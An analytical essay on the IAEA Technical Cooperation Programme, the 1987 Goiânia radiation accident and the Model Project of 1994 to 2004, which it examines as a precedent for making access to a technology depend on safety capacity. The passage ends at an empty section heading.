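# IAEA technical cooperation as a precedent for tying access to technology to safety capacity

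## How the IAEA programme works and what it promised

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with more than 180 member states and ties to the United Nations. It is best known for its inspectors, who check that countries with peaceful nuclear programmes are not building bombs. It also runs the Technical Cooperation Programme, which supplies member states with nuclear equipment, training, fellowships and expert advice for peaceful uses. Much of this support goes to areas other than nuclear power, such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and the control of tsetse flies. According to the IAEA, the programme was active in 150 countries and territories in 2023, including 35 of the least developed countries.

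Uncontrolled radiation harms people, so the programme also helps states write radiation laws and build a regulator, the national body that licenses, inspects and enforces. The programme is interesting as a precedent because it pairs access to a technology with the capacity to use it safely. Governments that want to spread artificial intelligence to poorer countries have to decide whether to do the same. The IAEA has been doing this for nearly seventy years, and has sometimes done it badly.

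### Safety and safeguards

The IAEA uses "safety" to mean protecting people and the environment from accidents and harmful radiation. "Safeguards" are a largely separate function, the inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

In the IAEA's statement to its Board of Governors in June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi reported both a safety problem and a safeguards problem. A drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, making backup diesel generation necessary. Radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt, but Grossi called it a serious compromise of nuclear safety. The strike raised no question about who might be making a weapon. In Iran, inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, which would be a safeguards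 problem even if all of it were undisturbed in its containers.

The legal footing differs too. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use, and the inspectors who come to look work for the agency. The treaty has no matching clause that obliges a state to run a competent radiation regulator. Safety stays in the hands of each government, and the IAEA works on it mostly by writing standards, giving advice and sending reviewers to states that ask for them. (Security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, is a third job, which the agency's budget headings usually lump together with safety.)

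### Eisenhower's offer

The idea of the agency comes from President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, now known as "Atoms for Peace". He proposed that the governments "principally involved", by which he meant the nuclear powers and the Soviet Union in particular, give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allot it to peaceful uses in medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity generation in parts of the world that had too little power. Disarmament was an equally important aim, since the material would come from national stockpiles.

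Eisenhower's speech promised little. He committed the United States to join in working out a plan and to submit it to Congress. He was bargaining with the other nuclear powers, and poorer countries appear in the speech only as beneficiaries, with no duties and no enforceable claims. He barely mentioned radiation safety. When he spoke of safe conditions for the pooled material, he meant safe from surprise seizure.

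The pool never became the agency's main business, partly because supplier states preferred to deal directly with their customers. But the idea that countries without nuclear technology should get some of it through an international body survived.

### The Statute

An international conference approved the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. Article II tells the agency to try to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy does for peace, for people's health and for their prosperity. The agency must also ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. The Statute therefore offered help in return for peaceful use from the start, but Article II does not mention safety.

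It enters through Article III.A.6, which empowers the agency to establish or adopt standards of safety and to provide for their application. The scope of that power matters a great deal here. The agency may apply its standards to its own operations, and to operations that use materials, services, equipment, facilities or information that it has supplied. For anything else a state does with atomic energy, the state has to ask. Assistance is therefore the main point at which the agency can bring its standards into a country without a separate invitation. (How much force the standards have beyond that is a question of national law.)

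Under Article XI, a state that wants help with a project sends a request explaining the project's purpose and extent, which is considered by the Board of Governors, the 35-member body that sets the agency's policy. Before approving the project, the Board must give due consideration to whether it is useful and feasible, whether its plans, funds, technical staff and proposed health and safety standards are adequate, and what the special needs of the less developed areas are. "Due consideration" is weaker than a veto, so a Board that looked at poor safety arrangements and approved the project anyway would not obviously have broken the Statute.

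The recipient then signs an agreement not to use the assistance for military purposes and to accept the relevant safeguards. Article XII lists what the agency may do afterwards, to the extent relevant to the project. It may examine the design of equipment and facilities, require the state to observe health and safety measures, call for records and send inspectors. If the state fails to correct a breach in reasonable time, the agency may suspend the assistance and take back what it supplied. Article XII is titled "Agency safeguards", though some of its powers concern safety in the modern sense, because the drafters separated safety and safeguards less strictly than the agency does now. The limit to what is relevant also excludes much of this oversight from some projects, since work on cassava or tsetse flies involves no nuclear material to count.

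Most assistance today follows simpler rules that the Board adopted in 1979. A recipient accepts them by signing a standard agreement, which repeats the pledge of peaceful use and adds a pledge to apply the agency's safety standards to the assisted work.

The recipient promises quite a lot, while the agency promises less than people tend to assume. The agency agrees to consider requests and, under Article XI, may help a state find outside finance, but it takes on no financial responsibility for the project. The Statute does not commit any member state to pay for equipment.

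### What Article IV of the NPT adds

When developing countries argue about assistance, they most often cite Article IV of the NPT, which took effect in 1970. Under it, all parties keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, provided they respect the treaty's ban on spreading or acquiring weapons. All parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have the right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing peaceful applications further, especially in states without nuclear weapons, taking into account the needs of developing areas.

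States made these promises to one another. The IAEA is not a party to the treaty and has no obligations under it. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the United States Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, describes the programme only as playing a role in facilitating Article IV. A state does not need to have joined the treaty to get help. IAEA officials told GAO that membership of the agency is enough, which is why some states outside the treaty have received assistance.

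Iran has made the strongest version of a recipient's claim to assistance. In a 2026 statement to the Board's technical cooperation committee, its delegate called participation in the exchange a right and facilitating it an obligation. He added that the Statute forbids the agency to attach political, economic, military or other conditions to its help. IRIB News published the statement in full in *The resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme have ended* (in Persian). Iran had an interest in this reading, since it was protesting at the time about delayed equipment and rejected experts. The reading is also incomplete, because Article III.C of the Statute bars such conditions where they are "incompatible with the provisions of this Statute", and Iran's paraphrase omits those words.

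A stricter reader could apply the missing words only to "other conditions" and conclude that every political condition is prohibited. Even then, a safety condition would be allowed, because Articles III, XI and XII provide for one. I see no serious textual argument that the agency lacks the authority to ask whether a state can handle a radioactive source before buying it one. The obstacle is more political. Article IV of the NPT contains no safety test, and a government that regards assistance as its due for giving up nuclear weapons can easily see such a test as an extra condition on something it has already earned. Donors use similar language when it suits them. The EU, in its statement on the *Technical Cooperation Report for 2025* (2026), supported the "demand-driven and non-discriminatory nature" of the programme.

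### From request to closure

Papua New Guinea's plans for cancer care show how a project originates. According to the IAEA, the country has received help with radiation medicine through the programme since 2012. The IAEA, the World Health Organization and the International Agency for Research on Cancer carried out a review in 2013, and the government began building a radiotherapy centre in response to its recommendations. The Ministry of Health then asked for a second review. Thirteen experts spent a week there in September 2023, examining the plans for the centre, visiting hospitals and meeting the national radiation safety body, among others. The IAEA officer responsible for the country's programme said he hoped some of the recommendations would be carried out in the next cycle of projects.

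A proposal for that cycle should fit the Country Programme Framework, in which a state and the IAEA agree the state's priorities for assistance over several years. The government sends the agency a short concept. In the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, the officer for the country and a subject specialist work on the concept. They ask whether it is feasible, whether the government is committed to it, who will do the work and, where radiation sources are involved, how the state controls them. The concept then becomes a full design with a budget and a schedule. According to GAO, the process starts about a year before approval.

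The Board's Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee then considers the proposals, and the full Board approves them. The committee took up the 2026–2027 programme on 17 November 2025, when Ghana's ambassador delivered a statement for the main group of developing countries (G-77, 2025). Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna, in its statement on the same programme, counted over 450 new projects. Diplomats reviewing that many projects presumably rely heavily on the Secretariat's appraisal, and its staff are best placed to notice if a proposal is weak on safety. The Board's approval also covers the whole life of a project, so members get no routine second vote if the equipment is delivered but the regulator has not been set up.

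Delivery takes three to four years on average. The agency buys equipment, sends experts, runs courses and places people abroad on fellowships, of which it granted about 1,600 a year at the time of the 2009 audit. It does not normally pay for hospitals. For large investments, it helps governments prepare what it calls bankable documents, which combine a feasibility study with a funding proposal they can take to a development bank. This follows the Statute, under which the agency helps to arrange funding that others supply. More than 20 countries had used this help by 2023, and Burundi had picked the site for its radiotherapy facility.

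A project closes when the last activity has ended, the national team has reported on the results, the state owns the equipment and the accounts balance. The state then has to keep the equipment running, staffed and inspected. GAO found that the agency made limited efforts to track whether results lasted.

### How the fund fills

Most of the programme's money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. Member states set a yearly target for the fund and suggest a share for each state, but payment is voluntary. In 2007 the suggested share for the United States was 25 percent, or about 19.8 million dollars, while many of the least developed countries had suggested shares below 1 percent.

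GAO found that 62 of the agency's 145 members paid less than their share in the same year, and 47 of those paid nothing. Yet the fund fell only $3.5 million, or about 4 percent, short of its $80 million target. Nearly a third of the membership could pay nothing with almost no effect on the fund because those states had small shares. If the largest donor alone had missed its payment, the shortfall would have been about six times as large.

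GAO also described contributions to the fund as fungible: nobody can assign them to a particular project or trace them to one. A donor that cares mainly about safety therefore cannot buy safety with its share. It can argue for safety on the Board, or it can pay for a chosen project through what the agency calls extrabudgetary contributions, which come on top of the fund and go where the donor directs. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), warns that money of this kind can give the payers too much influence over the agency's priorities. That is a fair worry, although earmarked money is also the obvious way to pay for safety work that recipients do not put at the top of their lists. (Recipients do ask for some: the EU listed safety and security among the three largest areas of spending in 2025.)

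More recent results look similar to those of 2007. The agency measures them by the rate of attainment, which is payments as a percentage of the target. For 2023 the IAEA reported payments of 91.3 million euros and attainment of 97.5 percent, which implies a target of about 93.6 million euros. Director General Grossi reported attainment of 95 percent for 2024 in his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of June 2025.

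The figures for 2025 are less certain. AllMind, a website with a machine-made summary of what appears to be Grossi's statement of November 2025, puts payments at 70.6 million euros by the end of October, or 72.1 percent of the year's target. If those figures are right, the target was about 98 million euros. They cover only ten months, so they do not show whether 2025 ended worse than 2024. There is no firm target or payment figure for 2026. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking member states for "predictable and sustainable" money for developing countries through the fund, as Global Issues reported in *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

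### The cash shortage of 2026

The agency's well-publicised money trouble of 2026 started in the regular budget, which members finance through assessed contributions. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* defines these as dues that a country accepts a legal obligation to pay when it joins, and that cover staff and core programmes. At the IAEA, this includes the safeguards inspectors.

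On 21 November 2025, the EU (2025) responded to Grossi's warning of a "serious liquidity situation" and linked it to late dues. By May 2026, the EU's statement on *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2025* (2026) put unpaid contributions at 124.2 million euros, nearly a third of the total assessed for 2025. The same statement called the agency's overall financial health stable, which is consistent with a cash shortage because members still owed the agency the money.

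In his opening remarks to the Board on 8 June 2026, Grossi told members that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU's statement *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), from the same meeting, repeated the warning and noted that more than half of the members had not yet paid their dues, including some of the largest contributors. The Korea Times named the United States and China, which together account for 45 percent of the budget, as late payers. It also reported Grossi's warning that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. The agency did get past August, but the crisis was still unresolved when its General Conference opened on 14 September.

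These warnings were about the regular budget, not the Technical Cooperation Fund. A member more than two years behind on its regular budget dues can lose its vote, but a member that pays nothing into the fund has broken no obligation. Projects still depend on both, because the fund pays for equipment, experts and fellowships, while the regular budget pays most of the Secretariat staff who appraise projects and see them through. If the agency cannot make its payroll, a project can stall even when the fund has money for it.

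## The Goiânia accident of 1987 and lost radioactive sources

A country can have a nuclear regulator and still lose track of dangerous material. This happened in Brazil in 1987, when a cancer therapy machine left behind in the city of Goiânia led to four deaths. The machine contained a radioactive source, a piece of radioactive material made for use in medicine, industry or research and usually sealed in a capsule. An orphan source is one that is under no regulatory control because it was lost, abandoned, stolen or never registered.

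The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) is the fullest account of the accident. Experts chosen by the Brazilian government supplied most of its information, which matters in assigning blame.

### The abandoned machine

The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia was a private clinic owned by a medical partnership. It had two machines that treated tumours with a beam of radiation, one using cobalt-60 and the other caesium-137. Brazil's nuclear authority, the National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), approved the import of the caesium source in June 1971. The operating licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for the source and required the clinic to tell CNEN about any significant change.

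Around the end of 1985, the clinic stopped operating at its old address. A new partnership took over other premises, and the cobalt machine went there. Ownership of what remained was in dispute, and the caesium machine stayed where it was. Nobody gave CNEN proper notice. Demolition crews then pulled down most of the building but left the treatment rooms derelict.

The source was 93 grams of caesium chloride, a salt that dissolves easily and crumbles to powder. Its activity was 50.9 terabecquerels, so about 51 trillion atoms decayed every second. Without shielding, it would give someone standing a metre away an absorbed radiation dose of about 4.6 gray an hour. The lowest estimated dose among the four people who died was 4.5 gray, so an hour at that distance could have been fatal.

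### From the clinic to the junkyards

Two men had heard that the old clinic held valuable equipment. By 13 September 1987 they had used simple tools to remove the assembly containing the source and had taken it home in a wheelbarrow. Both were vomiting that day. One saw a doctor, who attributed his symptoms to an allergic reaction to bad food. The other kept working on the assembly under a mango tree in his garden and punctured the capsule with a screwdriver. He thought the contents might be gunpowder and tried to light them.

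On 18 September he sold the pieces to a junkyard manager, who noticed that night that the capsule glowed blue. The manager took it into his house, and over the next three days neighbours and relatives came to look at it. Some went home with fragments the size of rice grains. Several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The manager's brother put some on the table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter handled it while she ate. She died, as did the manager's wife and two employees who had worked on the assembly to extract its lead. The manager had a higher estimated dose than any of them but survived, possibly because he spent more time out of the house, which spread his exposure over separate periods.

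The manager's wife connected the illnesses to the remnants. On 28 September she and an employee put the remnants in a bag, took them by bus to the city's public health department and told a doctor that they were killing her family. Several other victims had already gone to the Tropical Diseases Hospital, where one doctor was beginning to suspect radiation. The next morning a physicist visiting Goiânia borrowed a detector from a uranium prospecting office. The needle went to full scale while he was still some distance from the health department, so he assumed the instrument was broken and went back for another. He reached the department just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

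### The response

CNEN learned of the accident by telephone at three that afternoon, 16 days after the men had taken the source, and its first team arrived soon after midnight. The city had already turned its Olympic stadium into a screening centre. Monitoring teams eventually checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. Twenty people needed hospital treatment, and 28 had radiation burns.

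Crews found significant contamination in 85 houses and demolished seven. The 93 grams of caesium chloride produced about 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste, partly because officials under political pressure set very strict limits for the clean-up. According to *Goiania's Legacy*, published by the International Radiation Protection Association, the waste is now in a repository outside the city and must stay isolated for 300 years. That is ten half-lives of caesium-137, after which about a thousandth of the activity remains.

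An earlier IAEA cooperation programme had helped Brazil prepare for emergencies. It led to new laboratories and provided fellowships to train staff, including a physician whose training in radiological accidents proved extremely useful. But the programme focused on responding to accidents, and in 1985 Brazil had no way to notice that a clinic had closed and left a machine behind.

### Which control failed

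The clinic's initial licensing worked properly. CNEN required qualified staff, reviewed plans for new facilities and inspected them before they opened, and the clinic had followed this normal procedure. The problems began 14 years later, when the clinic moved.

The first control to fail was the requirement that licence holders report changes. It depended on them to report while one partnership was replacing another and ownership of the machine was in dispute.

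Inspection should then have caught the omission. CNEN issued the licences, but a 1975 law made the federal Ministry of Health responsible for inspecting medical facilities, and a 1976 decree passed the job to the states. The IAEA found that some states inspected more thoroughly than others. The machine sat in the old clinic for more than a year and a half, so a yearly visit by someone with a list of licensed sources would probably have found it.

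The IAEA put most of the weight on the licence holders. It argued that they bear the responsibility for a source's security and that regulation is only a check on how well they carry it out. As a statement of duty this is right, but as an explanation it is less convincing. Owners of clinics quarrel, retire and go bankrupt, and control of a source with a 30-year half-life has to survive all of that. The conclusion also suited CNEN, which organised the review meeting jointly with the IAEA. (CNEN did draw a harder lesson of its own, that inspection is only effective when some form of enforcement, such as professional liability, stands behind it.)

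The report's most useful and most modest suggestion is that the holder of a strong source send the regulator a postcard each time someone checks that the source is intact. A missing card would prompt the regulator to investigate, whereas under Brazil's rules CNEN had no reason to worry when it heard nothing from a clinic.

CNEN also had a structural weakness because it both produced and regulated radioactive materials. One of its institutes supplied most of Brazil's medical isotopes from its reactor and also inspected some outside users in the south. A regulator in this position may be tempted to be lenient with its customers, but there is no evidence that this contributed to the Goiânia accident. The caesium probably came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and the IAEA did not name CNEN's dual role as a cause.

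### Other orphan sources

Goiânia was fairly typical of radiation accidents that reached the public. The IAEA's list of fatal accidents from 1945 to 1987, which excludes patients and people exposed outside the Chernobyl site, includes 19 deaths among members of the public. Lost or removed sources caused 17 of them, in Mexico City, Algeria, Morocco and Goiânia. The IAEA also noted a "strikingly similar" accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983. Nobody died there, and the IAEA thought the Goiânia accident might also have caused no deaths if the caesium had not glowed and dissolved so easily.

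Later accidents fit the pattern to different degrees. In Samut Prakarn, near Bangkok, scrap workers cut open the head of a disused cobalt-60 therapy machine in early 2000, and three people died. Thailand had a nuclear regulator, but a company was keeping the machine in an unsecured car park without the regulator's authorisation. As in Goiânia, control failed after the machine went out of use.

In 1997, eleven border guards at a training centre in Lilo, Georgia, developed radiation injuries to their skin from caesium sources that the Soviet army had left at the site. There was no licence holder who could have reported the sources. The state that owned them had ceased to exist, and nobody had told the new occupants what was there. Control of the sources failed at the handover, so Lilo resembles the disputed ownership in Goiânia more than the licence holder's failure to give notice there.

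The IAEA Bulletin (2006) listed Brazil, Georgia and Thailand among the countries whose accidents showed why safety had to accompany nuclear assistance. But rich countries with long-established regulators lose sources too. The IAEA's *National Infrastructures for Radiation Safety* (2004) reported that the United States and the European Union had lost hundreds. Scrap metal plants in 20 countries had accidentally melted orphan sources about 60 times. A regulator makes losses less likely and easier to discover, but cannot realistically be expected to prevent them all.

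The IAEA reacted quickly to Goiânia. Its *Radiation sources* reported in 1988 that the agency had begun new programmes late in 1987 to help states control sources in use and deal with them afterwards. It planned direct help for a few states with no means of disposal, and offered others guidance and standard designs for storage. The much larger Model Project followed in the mid-1990s and helped states build whole systems of radiation safety, while many governments wrote the IAEA's standards into national law.

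### The Code of Conduct

The main international instrument on the subject is the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which the IAEA's Board approved in September 2003. A speaker in *Expanding Access to Peaceful Uses*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, described its central tenet as the principle that states should always maintain control of their sources. This applies from production to final disposal. The Code covers Categories 1 to 3 of the IAEA's five-category scale. Category 1 is the most dangerous and includes therapy sources like the one in Goiânia.

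Under the Code, each state should have suitable laws, a regulator that is effectively independent of those who promote or manage sources, a national register of at least its Category 1 and 2 sources, and a strategy for finding orphan sources. Before a state allows the export of a source in either category, it should satisfy itself that the importing country has the capacity to manage it safely. This extends the logic of IAEA assistance to commercial trade, since the supplier's government is supposed to ask about safety before the source leaves the country.

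The Code is not a treaty and is not legally binding, as the IAEA's General Conference expressly recognised when it welcomed the Code in 2003. The agency could not simply have imposed it on governments, because the Statute limits its safety powers. Governments could have negotiated a convention, as they had for nuclear power plants in the 1990s, but it would have bound only those that joined. They probably chose a code because it was quicker and asked less of them.

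States express support by writing to the Director General. An early IAEA count found that 137 had done so, and the agency's list of 26 August 2025, the latest available in 2026, has 153, which is most of its membership. The IAEA counted only 75 countries, about half as many, committed to the supplementary guidance on disused sources, which the Board approved in 2017, thirty years after Goiânia. Yet this guidance deals with the stage at which Brazil's controls had failed.

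A letter of support also does not show that a state has changed anything at home. The Philippines had made the commitment, yet the VCDNP described its nuclear research institute as having a mandate to both promote and regulate nuclear technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, objected to the lack of legal force, arguing that without a legal requirement to protect sources, a determined terrorist faces very low barriers to getting one (NTI, 2023). That may well be true of theft, but Goiânia suggests that a legal requirement may not be enough to secure abandoned sources, because the clinic ignored its legally binding duty to notify CNEN.

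### What is known about current losses

Since the 1990s, the IAEA has kept a database of incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control. States had reported 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025, including 730 thefts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The IAEA judged 3,147 of the incidents unlikely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use. These totals cover all radioactive material, not only lost sources, but industrial and medical sources make up most of what states reported stolen or missing.

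The yearly figures show no clear improvement. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports around 180 incidents a year since 2007. The IAEA (2025) announced 147 reports in 2024. There were 236 in 2025, but the rise came from states reporting older incidents late.

In 2024, 18 of the 20 reported thefts in the IAEA's data involved sources in the two least dangerous categories, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. Ten of those sources remained missing. One Category 2 source, strong enough to be very dangerous to people, was also missing when the state concerned reported the incident. The scrap trade still finds sources. In 2025, the IAEA saw a "persistent problem" in some countries with securing sources and detecting their unauthorised disposal, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

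The number of orphan sources is unknown. Reporting is voluntary, as Nuclear Engineering International notes, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Each of the others may have lost nothing or may have missed a loss. Brazil would have had nothing to report about Goiânia between the end of 1985 and September 1987, because no one had yet discovered the loss.

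## The Model Project of 1994 to 2004

Three years before the 1987 Goiânia accident, the IAEA began sending experts to developing countries to review how those countries controlled radiation. The IAEA Bulletin reported in 2006 that these Radiation Protection Advisory Teams carried out more than 60 missions between 1984 and 1995 and found widespread weaknesses. They briefed senior officials and left recommendations. Between 1989 and 1993, the agency also spent $23.5 million on training, experts and equipment under the same scheme.

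In 1993 the IAEA surveyed the states that received its help and found at least 52 without adequate radiation safety, although its teams had already visited most of them. Paulo Barretto, a senior official in the agency's technical cooperation department, called this a "shocking discovery" at an IAEA conference in Rabat in 2003. Governments had accepted the help and often ignored the advice. The agency had made this easy by answering requests one at a time without considering whether the country had adequate safety rules. In the IAEA Bulletin (1999), Barretto concluded that further assistance alone would not motivate governments to put the basic laws and institutions in place.

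### From answering requests to inviting states

The agency hired two consultants, who designed the Model Project on Upgrading Radiation Protection Infrastructure. Its purpose was to build what is now usually called safety infrastructure: the laws, regulator, trained staff, technical services and emergency plans that a state needs to control radiation risks.

Most of the consultants' plan was ordinary good management. The agency would stop waiting for requests and draw up a multi-year programme with each state. The government would formally commit to a schedule and a budget, and would appoint a coordinator with enough authority to carry them out. Every state would work through the same essential tasks, and the agency would assign managers who had no other duties. The plan also gave the agency something to withhold, because it would approve no further projects involving radiation for a country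 whose safety was inadequate.

Sources date the start of the project to either 1994 or 1996, and both dates are defensible. The proposal went to the Board's Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee in October 1993 (GOV/2696), and work began in January 1994. The agency then expected to help five or six states a year. At that rate, the last of the 52 would have waited about nine years to begin. In 1995 the agency drew up plans to go faster (GOV/INF/777), and in 1996 it invited all member states with known weaknesses to seek help. More than 50 responded, and most of them joined that year, which is presumably why the 2006 Bulletin articles date the launch to 1996.

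Another 29 states had joined the Model Project by 2001, and the total reached 91 in September 2004. The original plan allowed five years, but the states had not finished by the end of 2000 and asked for more time. The agency eventually extended the project to the end of 2004.

### Profiles, work plans and milestones

The agency began by finding out what each state already had. Mrabit, O'Donnell and Nogueira de Oliveira, in *A Proactive Approach for Improving Radiation Safety*, describe the country profile that IAEA staff compiled from mission reports, appraisals and official letters. The profile covered the regulator, transport, emergencies, training, and the protection of workers, patients and the public.

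Staff then compared the profile with the Basic Safety Standards, the international radiation protection standards that the IAEA and five other organisations published in 1996. The gaps became tasks in a work plan, each with a date and assigned to either the state or the agency. Some tasks were the same everywhere, such as licensing and listing every radiation source in the country. Others depended on what the state lacked, such as a particular piece of equipment. Work started only after the government officially approved the plan.

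The tasks fell under five Model Project milestones:

1. A legal and regulatory framework, including laws, regulations, a regulator with real powers, a working system for licensing and inspecting sources, and an inventory of them.
2. Control of workers' exposure, through monitoring of individuals and workplaces and proper dose records.
3. Control of patients' exposure in X-ray diagnosis, radiotherapy and nuclear medicine.
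4. Control of the public's exposure, including radioactive waste, consumer products and environmental monitoring.
5. Plans and resources for radiation emergencies.

(In 1999 the agency still counted four. It had put workers, patients and the public together, and listed waste separately.)

The other four Model Project milestones depend heavily on the first. A regulator without legal powers cannot make a hospital keep dose records, and an emergency team has trouble planning for sources that nobody has listed. The first milestone also covers the regular inspection that was missing in Goiânia.

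The agency supplied model laws and regulations that governments could adapt, along with software for keeping the inventory. By July 2003 it had trained more than 4,800 people and sent more than 1,700 expert missions. Training that the states organised themselves brought the number of trained staff to about 23,000.

### The grading scale

For most of the project's life, an assessor might describe work on an inventory as "started", "progressed" or "complete", according to the IAEA Bulletin. In 2003 the agency introduced numerical grades. It divided each milestone into items, such as the inventory or the regulator's staffing, and set a criterion for each item based on the Basic Safety Standards. A state received 0 for not meeting the criterion, 1 for meeting it partly, 2 for meeting it partly while carrying out a plan to do the rest, and 3 for meeting it in full.

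The scale made it much easier to compare states and to see which item was holding a state back. Its weak point is the step from 1 to 2, which a state earns by carrying out a plan. Two countries with equally incomplete inventories could receive different grades because one was working to complete its inventory. That distinction is useful to a project manager deciding where to send help, but it would be safer to treat the two countries alike when deciding whether to deliver a strong radioactive source.

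Beginning in 1999, the agency also sent outside experts to examine national regulators, and by 2003 they had visited 50 participating countries. A state had to request this peer review, and it had a reason to do so because the agency linked the review directly to the supply of sources.

### The Conditions for Assistance

A rule known as the Conditions for Assistance made access depend on safety. According to the 2006 Bulletin, the agency would approve the purchase of radiation sources only for countries that showed an adequate level of safety for the technology when they requested it.

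The later rule is narrower than the one the consultants proposed in 1993. Theirs covered every new project involving ionising radiation, and the test was whether the country was safe enough for the applications it already used. Under the later wording, the test applies to the purchase of sources and to the technology the state wants next. A country with badly run industrial sources could presumably still get training, advice and detectors, which may be what it needs. That makes the narrower rule easier to defend, though it gives the agency less leverage over sources already in the country.

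The condition goes back to GOV/2696, which put the consultants' approach before the committee in October 1993. The Board later approved the project as part of the programme starting in 1994. At the Rabat conference, the president's findings traced the condition to Article XI of the Statute and called effective safety measures a prerequisite for Board approval. That overstates Article XI, which requires only due consideration, so the firm rule needed a separate policy decision. *Why an Effective National Regulatory Infrastructure Is Essential*, by Mroz, Reber and colleagues, attributes today's rule to a Board resolution but gives neither its number nor its date. That resolution could be the approval of the original project or a later decision that narrowed the condition.

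It is hard to tell how strictly the agency applied the rule, because Barretto's Rabat speech, Mrabit and colleagues, and the Bulletin articles mention no state that the agency refused and no case in which it waived the condition. The best evidence that the rule had some effect is indirect. According to the IAEA Bulletin, managers began work on protecting workers before the legal framework was complete, so that the agency could deliver some technologies quickly once the legal issues were resolved. This suggests that deliveries did wait for laws. But a delay causes less friction than a refusal, so an agency that wants to stay on good terms with its members has good reason to prefer it.

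The condition applied only to sources that a state obtained through the IAEA, so a hospital or an oil company could avoid it by buying directly from a manufacturer. At Rabat, Barretto proposed that suppliers and buyers inform the agency when certain categories of source were shipped to developing countries. The agency could then have offered advice, but it could not have stopped the sale. The export provisions of the Code of Conduct address this gap.

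Mroz and colleagues, who are IAEA staff and wrote after 2011, confirm that the condition still applied after the Model Project. Before the agency supplies a source, the state must have a functional regulatory system consistent with the IAEA's standards. The country profiles have moved to an online platform, the Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS), where officials nominated by each state keep its information up to date. The agency can therefore check a request against current information, but it relies on the requesting state to provide that information. Mroz and colleagues do not explain who makes the final decision or how good a profile has to be.

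### Results

The table combines Barretto's figures for the 52 states in the first phase with Mrabit and colleagues' figures for 87 states in June 2004.

| Share of states with | 1999 (52 states) | 2001 (52 states) | 2003 (52 states) | June 2004 (87 states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiation safety law | 67% | 77% | 88% | over 80%, including laws close to passage |
| Regulations | 36% | 42% | 71% | over 75%, for the most hazardous uses |
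| A regulator | 65% | 77% | 85% | 65%, if effectively independent |
| A licensing and inspection system | 33% | 50% | 63% | over half for each |
| Monitoring of individual workers | 63% | 79% | 85% | over 80%, for those most at risk |
| Workplace monitoring | 50% | 56% | 58% | around 50% |
| Radioactive waste management | 13% | 19% | 30% | not reported |
| An emergency response plan | 13% | 19% | 30% | not reported |

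The figures for regulators appear to worsen between 2003 and 2004, partly because the group of states had grown and partly because the criterion had become stricter. The earlier figures include states that had established a regulator, while the 2004 figure includes only those whose regulator was effectively independent and had adequate powers. Creating a regulator is much easier than making it independent of the ministry or institute that runs the reactors and hospitals.

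Only 60 percent of the 87 states had enough qualified staff to do the regulator's work. More than 70 percent had an inventory of their major sources. Mrabit and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent had completed the first Model Project milestone, which they called much lower than expected. That figure may be slightly high, because the milestone required both a licensing system and an inspection system, and they reported that only "more than half" of the states had each. The IAEA Bulletin gave a firmer count of 48 states, or 55 percent, that met the essential requirements for both the legal framework and the protection of workers. The share was 68 percent in Europe, 63 percent in Asia and the Pacific, 57 percent in Latin America and 40 percent in Africa.

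The list for June 2004 omits an important item, enforcement. M. Bahran of Yemen's National Atomic Energy Commission presented preliminary grades for it at the IAEA conference in Rabat. Only about 30 percent of participating states, in West Asia and elsewhere, did well on enforcement, compared with 80 to 90 percent on legislation.

The grades also cast doubt on earlier claims of success. In 1999 the IAEA Bulletin reported that about 70 percent of participating states had achieved at least the first Model Project milestone. Barretto's later figures for the same year show that 67 percent had a law, but only 36 percent had regulations and 33 percent had a working system to license and inspect sources. The 70 percent therefore seems to have included states that had passed a law and done little else. *The IAEA Technical Co-operation Model Project on Upgrading Radiation Protection Infrastructure*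 (2003) reports a similar gap in its interim figures for September 2001, when about 77 percent of states had laws and about half had a working licensing system.

Progress on the last three Model Project milestones was slight. By 2003, 55 percent of the first 52 states had adequate controls in radiotherapy, but only 35 percent had them in X-ray diagnosis and 29 percent in nuclear medicine. In June 2004, most of the 87 states still had much of this work to do, and the agency was still developing the tools to measure progress. However, the agency had intensified these activities only from January 2000.

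Yemen is an example of what the project could do where a government wanted it. According to Bahran, the country had no radiation safety infrastructure before it joined in 1996. By 2003 it had adequate systems for licensing, inspection and enforcement, and he counted it among the best performers in West Asia. He was hardly a neutral judge, but the change is fairly easy to see because Yemen started from nothing. Bahran credited IAEA help and a strong national will, and thought both were necessary.

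### Why so many states fell short

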